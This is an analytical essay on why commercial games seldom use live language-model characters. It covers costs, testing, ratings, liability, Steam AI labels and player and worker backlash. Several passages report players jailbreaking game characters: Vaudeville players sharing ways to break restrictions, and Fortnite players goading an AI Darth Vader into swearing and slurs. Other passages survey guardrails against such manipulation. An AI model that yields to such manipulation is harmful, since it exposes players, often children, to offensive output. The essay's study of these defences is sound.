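Every NPC system that Mian and colleagues reviewed assumes a single player. In an online game, each player's machine keeps its own copy of the world, and a server synchronizes the copies. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the server has to generate an innkeeper's reply once and send it to everyone, rather than let each machine generate its own. If two players speak at the same moment, the server has to merge their questions or queue one. A player who gets the innkeeper to accept a false claim also changes the character for everyone who comes later.

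The rules of *Death by AI* avoid most of this cost and delay. Players all type a plan, wait, and get their verdicts together. Playroom could therefore combine several players' inputs in one round and still handle more than 1,000 requests per second at its peak. A shared fantasy world without rounds has no natural pause in which to do this.

Saving is a problem even in a single-player game. To restore a conversation exactly, the game has to store the character's memory, the full dialogue and the random numbers the model used, and the provider has to keep offering the same model. Providers retire models, and some of Lantz's prototypes got much worse when the underlying model changed.

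World models are the most ambitious kind of live-generated content, and by far the most expensive. A world model generates the game's images frame by frame in response to the player's controls. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated scenes at 24 frames per second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame. A world model has to run continuously during play, while an NPC's language model runs for only a second or two each time the player speaks.

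Even drawing one talking figure, a much simpler task, is expensive. *Runway Characters* includes a test of an open system that does this, Live Avatar, on five of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $10 for each hour of conversation, so two hours of play would use up the full price of a game sold once for $20. By comparison, fifty exchanges with GPT-6 Luna cost a little over one cent. Cost alone is therefore enough to explain why there are no commercial games built on world models, whatever their other faults. Lantz, for example, found Genie 3's worlds technically impressive but rather boring.

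### What falling prices should have produced

The price of text has fallen so fast that cost explains less about talking characters. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. It reports that the price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The rate of decline starts at 75-fold per year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of the model in the table above, did as well for $0.0004 a question.

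The same calculation gives a similar result for NPC dialogue. At its release in March 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a month of 1,500 exchanges would have cost $99 per player, too much for any ordinary game. The same usage now costs 38 cents with a better model. With prices falling 13-fold per year, the monthly cost per player for GPT-4's level of performance would have dropped to $7.60 by March 2024 and to under 60 cents by March 2025.

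*Death by AI* would now be cheap to run. Discord says it generated 1.2 billion tokens of text a day at its peak, while Inworld gives the same number for the whole first month. Even at the higher figure, with every token charged at Luna's output price, the text would cost $600 a day. Discord's figure works out to about 3,000 tokens for each of the 400,000 daily players, far below the 105,000 assumed in the table. A live game can evidently be popular with few tokens per player. The voices, at 35 million characters a day, would cost extra.

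If cost had been the main barrier, small teams should have released many successful text-based games with live models from about 2025 on. Such games need no speech, tolerate a two-second delay and take only months to make. Their audience should also have passed *AI Dungeon*'s 2021 peak. Companies with their own data centres should have moved first, because they pay the least for inference. But Google's best-known effort is a research demonstration, and the live features that large publishers have added are mostly optional extras. *Death by AI* found 20 million players in three months, but nothing comparable has followed, even though the same game would now cost far less to run.

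The benchmarks may overstate how much cheaper a good character has become. Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and a model that answers science questions cheaply may still tell dull stories, as Playroom's players noticed. Estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a fall of 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Even at 3.23-fold, GPT-4's $99 a month would have fallen below $2 by now. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, worried that investors are subsidising today's prices. A studio that plans to run a game for ten years has reason to fear that prices will rise, although a local model would protect it.

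Cost and delay explain scripted characters better at large studios than at small ones. A big-budget game released in 2026 probably went into production between 2020 and 2023, when generating dialogue live was either impossible or extremely expensive, and studios rarely redesign a game around a new technology halfway through production. Games that large studios planned after prices collapsed should start to come out around 2027 or 2028. If those games also use scripted characters, cost will be a poor explanation for them too.

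## The explanation from content control and liability

A studio that can afford to run a live model in its game is still responsible for what the model says. The model's lines appear under the studio's name, and sometimes come from a licensed character, but nobody at the studio has read them beforehand. If a player records an offensive reply, the clip may reach more people than ever enjoyed the feature. AI dialogue is usually an optional extra, so a cautious publisher has little to gain from it and a lot to lose.

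### Testing lines that do not exist yet

Game testers need to reproduce faults. A tester writes down the steps that led to a fault, and a programmer changes the game until those steps no longer produce it. This works because a scripted game responds the same way to the same input. A language model's reply depends on the player's exact words, the conversation so far and usually a random draw among likely next words. Even with the randomness turned off, small changes in context can alter the reply, as Mian and colleagues point out in their review of 42 research systems. A tester who gets an innkeeper character to say something vile may never see that line again, and can't easily tell whether a fix removed the fault or only one wording of it.

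Studios can still test statistically. If a tester checks *n* replies and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The million daily players assumed in the cost estimate would get 50 million replies a day, so a model that misbehaved once in a million replies would do so 50 times a day. To show that it misbehaves less than once a day, the studio would need about 150 million clean replies. GPT-6 Luna could generate them for roughly $37,500, which a studio could afford. But no staff could read them all, so another model would have to judge them, and it would also make mistakes.

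The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what players will type, but players of *Vaudeville*, a detective game with LLM characters, deliberately broke the characters' restrictions and shared the methods that worked. A failure rate measured on ordinary conversation doesn't account for a trick that thousands of people copy from a video the next day. The studio would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model, and in every language it sells in, because models are weaker outside English.

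### What a rating board can rate

Age ratings similarly assume that buyers will see the content the rater played or the publisher described. Under PEGI, which covers more than 35 European countries, raters in the Netherlands and Britain play a game before they issue its rating, and publishers can't release on a range of consoles without one, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). For digital games, publishers fill in a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games* explains that its questions cover the criteria of rating boards around the world. Mian and colleagues conclude that a studio can't guarantee a rating for a model that can say almost anything.

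That goes a little too far, because rating boards already deal with unpredictable speech from other players. The ESRB, the North American board, bases its age rating on a game's content and context and gives notice of player interaction separately, as Wccftech's *The ESRB Won’t Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes* reports. Since June 2026, a newly submitted game that lets players communicate without any blocking, muting, moderation or reporting gets an 18 from PEGI, which rates the safeguards in this category because it can't rate the conversations.

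A board could treat AI characters the same way, but the published categories don't mention them. The ESRB's "Users Interact" notice covers voice or text chat with others online and the sharing of player-made content, according to the trade association ESA. The four new risk categories in the slides from PEGI (2026) cover purchases, paid random items, incentives to return and unrestricted communication. An innkeeper run by a model is not another user, so a publisher has to guess how a board would treat one. A wrong guess matters more because PEGI planned to start reviewing some older games too, from 1 October 2026.

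None of this binds a developer who sells only on Steam. PEGI's representatives complained at the June meeting that Steam and Apple are outside their system and that Steam shows a PEGI rating only if the publisher wants one. If ratings were the main barrier, live characters should be much more common in PC games than on consoles.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite* as a character players could recruit to their squad and talk to. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his replies, and a synthetic copy of James Earl Jones's voice spoke them. Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, had died the year before. He had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice (Game File, *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*), and his family endorsed the character in the announcement from Disney, which owns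 *Star Wars*.

Epic had taken precautions. Its instructions to the model ruled out romantic and sexual language, politics, negative talk about bodies and much else. Children under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission. Players could report anything Vader said, and he would leave the squad of anyone who kept trying to make him break the rules.

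On his first morning in the game, Fortnite's AI Darth Vader cursed back in Jones's voice at a player who had cursed at him. In another clip he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic replied that he had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens", presumably because the slur is also British slang for a cigarette. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reported racist slurs as well. According to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic told a reporter that it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. Epic added a separate fix for the slur.

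A list of banned words can catch a curse, but it works poorly for words that also have an innocent meaning, since the filter must either block both uses or judge what the player intends. No safety filter would have caught Vader's remarks beside an officially licensed Jeep in the game. He asked a player whether the Jeep Wrangler was proving less inspiring than expected. When the player agreed, Vader said he saw little purpose in it and recommended the Force. The exchange is funny and inoffensive, but a sponsor would not have approved it.

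The next problem concerned labour. On 19 May, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, a company that Epic wholly owns. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleges that the company changed working conditions without notice or bargaining when it used AI voices to replace union members' work on *Fortnite*. In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA supported the right of performers and their estates to control digital copies of the performers, but objected on behalf of the living actors who had previously imitated Vader's voice for games. Epic had permission from all of Vader's rights holders, but this did not settle its obligations to those actors.

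Fear of such episodes doesn't seem to have been decisive for Epic, which went on to offer AI characters more widely. In April 2026, Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) announced a trial of them for the people who build "islands", the player-made games inside *Fortnite*. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) then announced that island makers could release islands with such characters to the public. This came with new terms. Epic supplied 36 characters from *Fortnite*'s own cast, with voices modelled on actors who had agreed to that use, and locked some of them so that island makers can't alter how they talk. Epic can also fix an online game within the hour, which the publisher of an offline game that runs a local model can't do once the game is on players' machines.

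### Who answers for a bad reply

According to the law firm Fenwick, stores and regulators look first to whoever shipped the game. Its *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026) warns studios that "the model said it" is no defence and that the legal question shifts from what a studio wrote to whether it built reasonable safeguards. A studio also can't easily claim to be a passive host of players' content when its own model wrote the text. This is advice from a firm that sells such advice, not a court ruling, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

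The model's supplier is a less obvious target for lawsuits, because the studio picks the game's character, instructions and audience. OpenAI had faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself. Stores mostly protect themselves by asking questions before release. Fenwick expects them to ask about rate limits, blocked topics, human oversight and logs, and Valve already asks about guardrails. Rating boards classify what the publisher shows or declares to them, so the publisher is mainly responsible if it describes its model wrongly.

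Epic now also holds island makers responsible for their own characters. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) require each island to have an IARC rating and its personas to fit that rating. The rules forbid personas that give medical or mental health guidance or play a romantic partner. Makers who break the rules can lose their accounts.

Those two prohibitions match the concerns of American legislators. In the first seven months of 2026, 16 states passed chatbot laws, ten of which contained specific provisions for minors, according to JCOTS. Most of the laws target emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, signed in October 2025, exempts a video game's bot only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game, so an innkeeper character who will talk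 about anything does not qualify. JCOTS thinks it makes little sense to separate "companions" from other chatbots, since the risks come from the technology and its design. On that view, a game character who remembers the player and seems to care would need the same scrutiny as a companion app.

European rules are less strict about live characters. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and it set August 2026 as the start date. This is easy to do for an innkeeper in a single-player game but takes more thought in an online world where people play some of the characters. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, including game chat, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million (Reed Smith, 2026). A game in which players can talk only to software probably falls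 outside it.

Copyright raises the questions of whether a model's output copies someone else's work and whether the studio owns that output. Fenwick notes that models sometimes reproduce recognisable passages and that a studio can be liable even if it didn't intend to copy. On ownership, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright doesn't protect material made entirely by AI, and that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author. It does protect what a person adds by editing, selecting or arranging. A studio can therefore own its artist's changes to a generated monster, but probably not a monster that a model invents during play, though it still owns the surrounding game. This gives studios a small reason to prefer pre-generated content, but it can't explain much of the gap, because half of new Steam games now disclose AI content despite the same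 uncertainty.

### What the controls cost

Studios can find little ready-made help in the research. Of the 42 systems that Mian and colleagues reviewed, only two had runtime guardrails, meaning working components that check or restrict the model while the game runs. These were the murder mystery *Killer on Board* and a simulation about child safety. Even the child-safety system had not been tested against users trying to break it. The count is weaker evidence about commercial practice, since over half of the systems were not built around characters that players meet, and Epic had filters from the first day.

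By far the most common control, used in 37 of the 42, was an instruction telling the model who it is and how to behave. Restricting topics this way costs almost nothing, but it is also the easiest control for a determined player to get around. It also makes characters evasive. An innkeeper who deflects every question about the king's politics reminds the player that the character is following rules.

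Output filters check each reply before the player sees it. A word list is fast but crude, while a second model judges meaning better but adds cost and delay. Either can block lines that the story needs, such as a villain's threats or a murderer's talk of killing. Only one of the reviewed systems passed its text through a moderation service.

A studio can also leave dialogue fairly free and limit its effects on the game. In Epic's system, a model's reply can include a value from a set that the island maker has defined, and the game acts on that value. In Epic's example, the player must convince a guard that they are worthy to enter a tournament. If the model decides that the player has succeeded, the castle gates open. The model can't burn down the castle, because nobody wrote an event for that. This protects the game's rules and save files well but doesn't prevent foul language. The player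 can argue in many ways but can reach only the outcomes the designer built. GROMIT restricts the input instead. Its designers choose which parts of the scene the model receives, so the code the model writes can't affect the rest.

Approved variants, such as the pre-written lines of the BPST system, give the studio the most control because testers and raters can read everything. But a player who asks an unexpected question gets an answer to a different question. Each step towards safety removes some of the openness that made people want a live model.

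### Chatbots run the same risks

Unpredictable output has not kept ChatGPT and other chatbots off the market. They swear, invent facts about real people and talk to children, and their makers keep offering them while families sue. More than a billion people use AI, and surveys cited by JCOTS found that about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots.

A game publisher can reasonably judge the same risk differently, though. A chatbot company has to accept the hazards of conversation or close, because conversation is its product, but a shooter or a farming game works without it. People also know that chatbots make mistakes, which makes a foul remark from one easier to dismiss than the same remark from Vader, spoken in a dead actor's voice by a character that another company owns and sells to children. That company can respond by refusing the publisher's next licence.

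The audience is also younger than many people assume. The ESRB gave its "Everyone" rating to 52% of the console and boxed games it rated in 2025, and rated 90% as suitable for 13-year-olds (ESRB, *Rating Category Breakdown*, 2026). A console publisher needs a rating, while a chatbot company can put its product on a website without one. Players also have a different motive from chatbot users, most of whom want help with something. Plenty of people in *Fortnite* enjoyed making Vader swear more than playing the game.

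These differences give publishers with famous characters, young players and console releases good reason to be cautious. But Epic has all three and went ahead, and the differences apply even less to small studios. Someone who makes a horror game for adults and sells it only on Steam has no licensed character to protect, no need for a PEGI rating and no sponsor to upset, and can warn buyers on the store page that generated dialogue may include swearing. Thousands of small developers on Steam have equally little to lose, yet live-generated content appears in only 2% to 3% of the games that disclose AI.

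## The explanation from opposition by players and workers, and from disclosure labels

A small developer with nothing to lose if an AI innkeeper swears may still worry about how customers will react to the use of AI. Many players and many people who make games dislike generative AI in games, and Steam shows shoppers a label on games that contain it. If the label halves a game's sales, avoiding AI makes business sense whatever the technology can do. But about half of the games released on Steam in October and November 2026 carry the label, so hostility explains the shortage of live models only if it deters developers from using them more than it deters them from using AI art.

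### Valve's rules, 2023 to 2026

In mid-2023 Valve was rejecting some games with AI-made art. An anonymous developer posted the rejection letters on Reddit, and PC Gamer's *Valve is scrutinizing games with AI assets on Steam* quoted them. Valve would not ship the game unless the developer could confirm owning the rights to all the data used to train the image generator. Hardly any users of commercial image generators could confirm that, because companies usually train them on other people's pictures. The developer reworked the art by hand until no obvious signs of AI remained, but Valve rejected the game again. Valve confirmed the policy in early July, according to The Decoder's *Valve rejects Steam games with AI content over copyright concerns* (2023), and said it reflected copyright law, not "our opinion". Valve applied the policy unevenly, since other games with openly AI-made art stayed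 on sale.

Valve replaced these refusals with a disclosure rule on 10 January 2024, according to TechRadar's *Steam softens its stance on AI-generated content* (2024). Developers no longer had to prove anything about training data. They now promise that a game contains nothing illegal or infringing, as they do for human-made content. They also describe their use of AI for a label on the store page. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) pointed out that people who want to avoid AI games could now spot them.

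Valve takes extra precautions with games that generate content live. It asks developers about their guardrails, and it added a button to the Steam overlay, a menu players can open over a running game, for reporting illegal content that a model produces (PC Gamer, *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, 2026). It also bans live-generated adult-only sexual content because it considers the legal and customer risks too great. Adult-only games appear to disclose AI about twice as often as other Steam games, so the ban may rule out live models for some of the developers keenest on AI.

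Valve's documentation also requires a developer who connects a game to an outside AI service to manage players' access to it and collect any payment through Steam, whether in the game's price, per use, by subscription or as a one-off add-on. This seems to rule out games in which players use their own paid access to a model.

In January 2026, Valve narrowed its AI disclosure form. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the new wording, in which Valve says that "efficiency gains" from AI tools are not its concern. Developers must disclose AI content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, story and translation. Video Games Chronicle reports that they must also still declare AI material on the store page or in marketing, and any images, audio or text that a model creates during play. A game with one AI-made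 poster on a wall gets the same store page heading as a game made almost entirely by a model.

None of these rules stops a developer from selling a game with ordinary live dialogue, so any deterrent effect has to come from how customers react to the label.

### The argument over labels

Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, says AI labels on game stores "make no sense". As Bazzaz and Cooper summarize his reasoning, nearly all game production will soon involve generative tools, so declaring them is as arbitrary as declaring the programming language. Sweeney has an interest in the matter, because Epic offers AI features to game makers and runs a store that competes with Steam. Other developers complain that the label alone draws bad reviews, no matter how little AI a game contains or how good the result is.

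Most people in the industry seem to disagree with Sweeney. The trade site GamesIndustry.biz surveyed 826 of them soon after the January change, and 88.4% thought Valve should make developers declare generative AI (PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative*). When asked about limiting this requirement to content that players consume, 48.7% opposed the limit and 32.1% supported it. About 77% said they would declare AI on their own game's page even if they had used it only for early concepts. The sample leans towards small studios, but those are the studios that critics of the label want to protect.

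About half the respondents wanted a checklist showing exactly how a developer had used AI. This would answer Sweeney's best point, because shoppers could then tell a game with an AI-made poster from a game full of machine-made art. The checklist would not help a developer whose customers object to any use of AI. One respondent wrote that developers disclose AI only because players care, and will stop when players stop caring.

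Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments outside games, by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than people who hadn't used it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. A developer who uses AI therefore loses some trust by disclosing it, more if someone else exposes it, and none if nobody notices.

### What players say

Two surveys differ widely on how many players object. Quantic Foundry, a firm that studies what motivates gamers, asked 1,799 people about AI between October and December 2025. According to GamesMarket's *Quantic Foundry*, 85% had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative answer on offer. In the firm's 2024 survey, 79% had been negative about blockchain-based games and 46% about "AI-generated quests/dialogue". A year later the firm asked about quests and dialogue separately,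 and 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue.

These respondents were enthusiasts. They answered the AI questions after completing a profile of their gaming motivations, and 95% of them counted as core or hardcore gamers. Those who cared more about story, the natural audience for talking characters, were more negative, but the correlation was only −0.12. Interest in story therefore accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in attitudes.

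The newsletter GameDiscoverCo got a much milder answer in the summer of 2026, when it asked about 3,800 committed Steam users, recruited through giveaways, how they felt about buying a game with an AI disclosure. Carless's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* reports that 43% had no great problem with it, 26% were neutral and 31% were negative. Only 8.1% of all respondents said they would never buy such a game, according to WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games*.

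The surveys asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that players changed their minds within a year. Quantic Foundry asked what people think of the technology, and GameDiscoverCo asked whether a label would put them off a purchase. Many people dislike how a product is made and still buy it. Neither sample was random, and people who enter giveaways may be less particular than people who fill in long questionnaires about their hobby.

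Attitudes also depend on what the AI did. In about half of the 2,100 usable written answers Carless collected, respondents accepted AI for some purposes and not others. Help with coding was the most widely accepted use, with 239 mentions, ahead of prototypes and placeholder art with 119. Yet 56% of respondents wanted developers to disclose the use of AI coding tools too. Most people apparently want to know even about uses they don't mind, so the label is a poor guide to what they will boycott.

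### Reviews of labelled games

Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews, about a third of them for games with an AI label and the rest for games that players had tagged as using procedural generation. Reviewers recommended the game in 68.4% of reviews of the labelled games and 86.3% of reviews of the procedural ones.

Price makes a large difference to that gap.

| Share of reviews recommending the game | Paid games | Free games |
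|---|---|---|
| With an AI label | 78.9% | 50.1% |
| With a procedural generation tag | 86.9% | 83.1% |

The gap is 8 points among paid games and 17.9 when free games are included, partly because free games supply about 36% of the reviews of labelled games but only 16% of the reviews of other games. Bazzaz and Cooper think players judge AI harshly in games that look like low investments. Players can also review a free game in protest without paying for it. One reviewer found a free game reasonably fun but voted it down to avoid helping make AI art normal.

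The free-game result is shaky, though. When Bazzaz and Cooper sort games by genre, the labelled games in Steam's "Free To Play" category do slightly better than the procedural ones (74.5% against 73.1%), and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. They may differ because a few heavily reviewed free games fall under other genres, such as action, where labelled games do worst.

The paper's main statistical result is an odds ratio of 0.63. The odds of a recommendation are the share of positive reviews divided by the share of negative ones. They are 6.6 (86.9 ÷ 13.1) for paid procedural games and 3.7 (78.9 ÷ 21.1) for paid games with AI labels, a raw ratio of 0.56. Bazzaz and Cooper got 0.63 after controlling for whether the game was free, whether it was in Early Access (on sale before it was finished) and how long the reviewer had played. Their model has a separate term for free games with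 AI labels, so the 0.63 appears to describe paid games only. If 87% of reviewers would otherwise recommend a paid game, this ratio implies that about 81% would recommend it with an AI label. For free games, the extra term of 0.36 lowers the ratio to 0.23.

The paper's three controls leave out most of what makes a game good or bad, and the paper has no measure of budget, team size or marketing. Its comparison group is also skewed toward games that found an audience. Players add the procedural generation tag by voting, so a game normally needs an audience to get the tag, while Valve's rule puts the AI label on every game whose developer declares AI, including games that found no audience. The procedural group also goes back to 2010, while almost all the labelled games came out in 2024 and 2025.

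Few reviewers complain about AI. Only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mention it, and 49.5% of those recommend the game. Removing the reviews that mention AI raises the recommendation rate for labelled games from 68.4% to 69.3%, so open complaints about AI account for about one point of an 18-point gap. Some players who dislike a game's AI art may call it ugly without mentioning AI. But the simplest reading is that most reviewers who didn't recommend a labelled game disliked the game itself.

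Playing time fits that reading too. Half of the reviewers of labelled games had played for less than two and a half hours, compared with about six hours for procedural games. Excluding reviewers who had played for less than two hours, Steam's limit for refunds, raises the rate by ten points for labelled games and four for procedural games. People may be leaving because they notice the AI art or because the game has little in it.

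*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) looked for complaints about AI in negative reviews. It started with 602 games, matching unlabelled games to labelled ones by Steam category and approximate number of reviews, but only 70 labelled and 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to analyse. AI-related keywords turned up at a rate of 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. The 95% interval for this 5.1-point difference runs from −3.0 to 12.9, so the data are compatible with no difference. The keyword list includes "lazy", "soulless" and "stolen", which people used to describe bad games long before image generators existed, and this presumably explains the high rate for unlabelled games. With only 19 unlabelled games, the study couldn't have reliably detected a moderate effect.

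Madanamootoo and Alla don't find a gap in ratings. They report that labelled games in a sample they checked had a median of 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. Madanamootoo's company sells AI planning tools to game developers. Their median also gives every game equal weight, while Bazzaz and Cooper's headline figure pools all the reviews, so games with more reviews count for more.

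### Sales of labelled games

Ross Burton of the market data firm Game Oracle asked how many reviews a game would get if its developer used AI, compared with the same game made without it (Burton 2025, in *AI in Games*). Steam doesn't publish sales, so as a proxy Burton counted reviews in the first month after release, when most games sell most of their copies. The sample was 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% had AI disclosure labels.

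The labelled games averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the others, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. After Burton adjusted for developer experience, publisher, genre and release date, the labelled games had 52.6% fewer reviews than comparable games. fragwyz's census is consistent with this result.

Burton also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away the penalty. After accounting for publisher and experience, it would have to multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and also cut reviews by 22% (PC Gamer, *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*).

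A developer who can't pay an artist could easily have more than 2.7 times the odds of using AI art, and a game made on so little money could easily lose a fifth of its reviews through weaker marketing and less polish. Game Oracle says that it couldn't measure budget, marketing or production quality cleanly. The 53% is better read as the combined effect of the label and everything that tends to come with it.

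Burton found a bigger penalty for more accomplished developers and none for low-quality games, and concluded that stigma hurts studios that would otherwise have succeeded. Stigma could produce this pattern if fans of a respected studio feel let down by AI, since a game that would have sold very little anyway has few fans to disappoint. But an experienced studio may also turn to AI when a project is late or short of money, and such a game would sell poorly even without a label.

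The survey answers suggest that the label can't account for the whole 53%. If all of the 31% who felt negative in GameDiscoverCo's survey refused to buy labelled games, sales would fall by 31%. If the 8% refused and the other 23% bought half as often, sales would fall by about 20%. The loss could be bigger if real buyers are more hostile than the panel, as Quantic Foundry's sample was, or if Steam gives less prominence to games that start slowly, so that a small early loss grows.

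### Testing the label by itself

To separate the effect of a label from the effect of the game itself, a researcher has to show similar people the same games and vary only what they know about how the games were made. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports such an experiment. Participants designed small computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others with no human involved. Consumers tried a game and then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from. A random draw set the actual price, so nobody gained by misstating their figure.

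The researchers told some consumers, chosen at random, whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and told the others nothing. Consumers who weren't told paid an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who were told paid 6.0 cents more. If the information had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 79% of the time. The consumers who were told had taken the information in, since they later remembered who had designed 92.8% of the games. The others couldn't tell, and gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human work and the human games a 58% chance.

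This is the best evidence that the label itself may deter few buyers, but the experiment differed from Steam in several ways. Every game contained code from an AI agent, so consumers compared AI alone with a person using AI, and nobody could choose a game made without it. No artist the players cared about lost a job. People played for about a minute, with only cents at stake, no reviews to read and no friends to judge their purchase. They came from an online research panel on which 83% already used AI tools. A real boycott among fans who talk to each other all day might not show up in such an experiment.

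An earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper seems to point the other way. Players tried short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* and guessed whether a person or an AI had made them. They guessed barely better than chance, and those who believed a level was AI-made rated it less fun. But the players formed that belief while playing, so some may have blamed AI for a level they already disliked.

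Valve could settle the question by hiding the label from a random half of shoppers for a month and comparing sales of the same games, but this is unlikely because it would withhold information Valve has promised to customers. A rougher test could use the late labels that fragwyz found, comparing the change in each game's sales after its label appeared with the change for similar games that never got one. Each game stays the same before and after the label, so differences in quality would not affect the result. None of these studies of Steam made this comparison.

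### Workers

Game developers have turned against generative AI faster than they have adopted it. In the Game Developers Conference's annual survey, the share of respondents who thought it was having a negative effect on the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The share who saw a positive effect fell from 21% to 13% to 7% over the same years, as Madanamootoo and Alla report. Many developers fear for their jobs, since the industry laid off roughly 44,000 people between 2022 and 2025, though only 6% of respondents affected by layoffs said their company had cited AI as a reason.

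Workers' opposition probably does hold down the use of generative AI inside studios. In the GamesIndustry.biz survey, 78.1% said they never used AI, and two-thirds said their studio used no generative tools. Only 3.5% used it to generate assets, 2.3% voices and 1.8% text, and about 85% thought nobody should ever use it for voices, text or music. Managers rarely required it, as only 3.5% of respondents had ever been told to use AI. By contrast, roughly a third of new releases on Steam disclosed AI content by the middle of 2026. A likely reason for the difference is that many of those games come from people working alone, who have no colleagues to object and no artist whose job is at risk.

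Voice actors have gone furthest in turning opposition into rules. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck against major game companies from July 2024 to June 2025. The two sides had already settled many other points, so the strike was mainly about AI, including whether AI protections would cover performers who supply only movement. In July 2025, 95% of voting members approved a new contract. It immediately raised pay by about 15% and requires companies to disclose their plans and get a performer's consent before using a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a voice or likeness). Performers may also suspend that consent for new material during a strike.

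The contract permits replicas under terms that cause more problems for live characters than for scripted ones. A scripted game already has its recordings, so a later strike doesn't affect what players hear. A live character says something new in every conversation, so it could lose its voice during a strike if the right to suspend consent covers games already on sale. Studios can avoid the problem by using voices from actors who have agreed to open-ended use, as Epic did for *Fortnite*'s island makers.

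The strike explains little of the shortage of live-generated games. The contract covers only performers who work for companies that have signed it. A text adventure needs no actors, and a solo developer who uses a synthetic voice probably wouldn't have hired a union member anyway.

### Studios that backed down

Protest has made some well-known studios and organisations change course. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from the role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its makers had used AI-generated placeholder images during development, against the awards' rules, and had patched out the ones that slipped into the release. The same month, the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a new *Postal* game within days of announcing it, after fans accused its makers of using AI art. Larian Studios, which made *Baldur's Gate 3*, had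 been using AI to explore early ideas. After weeks of criticism, studio head Swen Vincke said in January 2026 that Larian would stop using the tools for concept art.

All three cases concern still pictures or promotional art, and at Larian and in *Clair Obscur* the AI images were never meant for the finished game. The studios lost little by giving the images up, and none of the three had a live model to remove.

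Hit games have survived the anger commercially. *Clair Obscur* kept its Game of the Year prize from the much larger Game Awards. PC Gamer reports that *Crimson Desert* has sold millions of copies despite its own AI placeholders, but also that people have talked more about AI in the new *Crazy Taxi* than about anything else in the game. The developer of *Arc Raiders*, a surprise success, called the backlash "sensational" in Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026). Activision kept selling AI-made cosmetic items in its popular shooter after Steam's disclosure form led it to admit to them, Aftermath reported.

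### Whether opposition keeps AI out

Opposition has not stopped developers from using AI to make content before release. The share of new Steam games labelled as using AI roughly doubled in each of the last two years, while attitudes among committed players and professionals got worse. Most of those games come from people with no reputation to lose. Famous studios risk more because they have fans who feel betrayed and journalists who write about it. Burton's finding of a larger penalty for accomplished developers fits this, though the size of that penalty is doubtful.

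Opposition also gives developers a reason to hide their use of AI. Burton assumed that they declare it honestly, because deceiving the store that controls their income would be the bigger risk. But only 17% of the players GameDiscoverCo surveyed thought developers fully disclose AI-made images and sound, and Carless suspects that the drawbacks of a label encourage developers to leave things out. Some reviewers compare the developer's statement with what they see on screen, and a few have looked up archived store pages to catch developers changing their statements.

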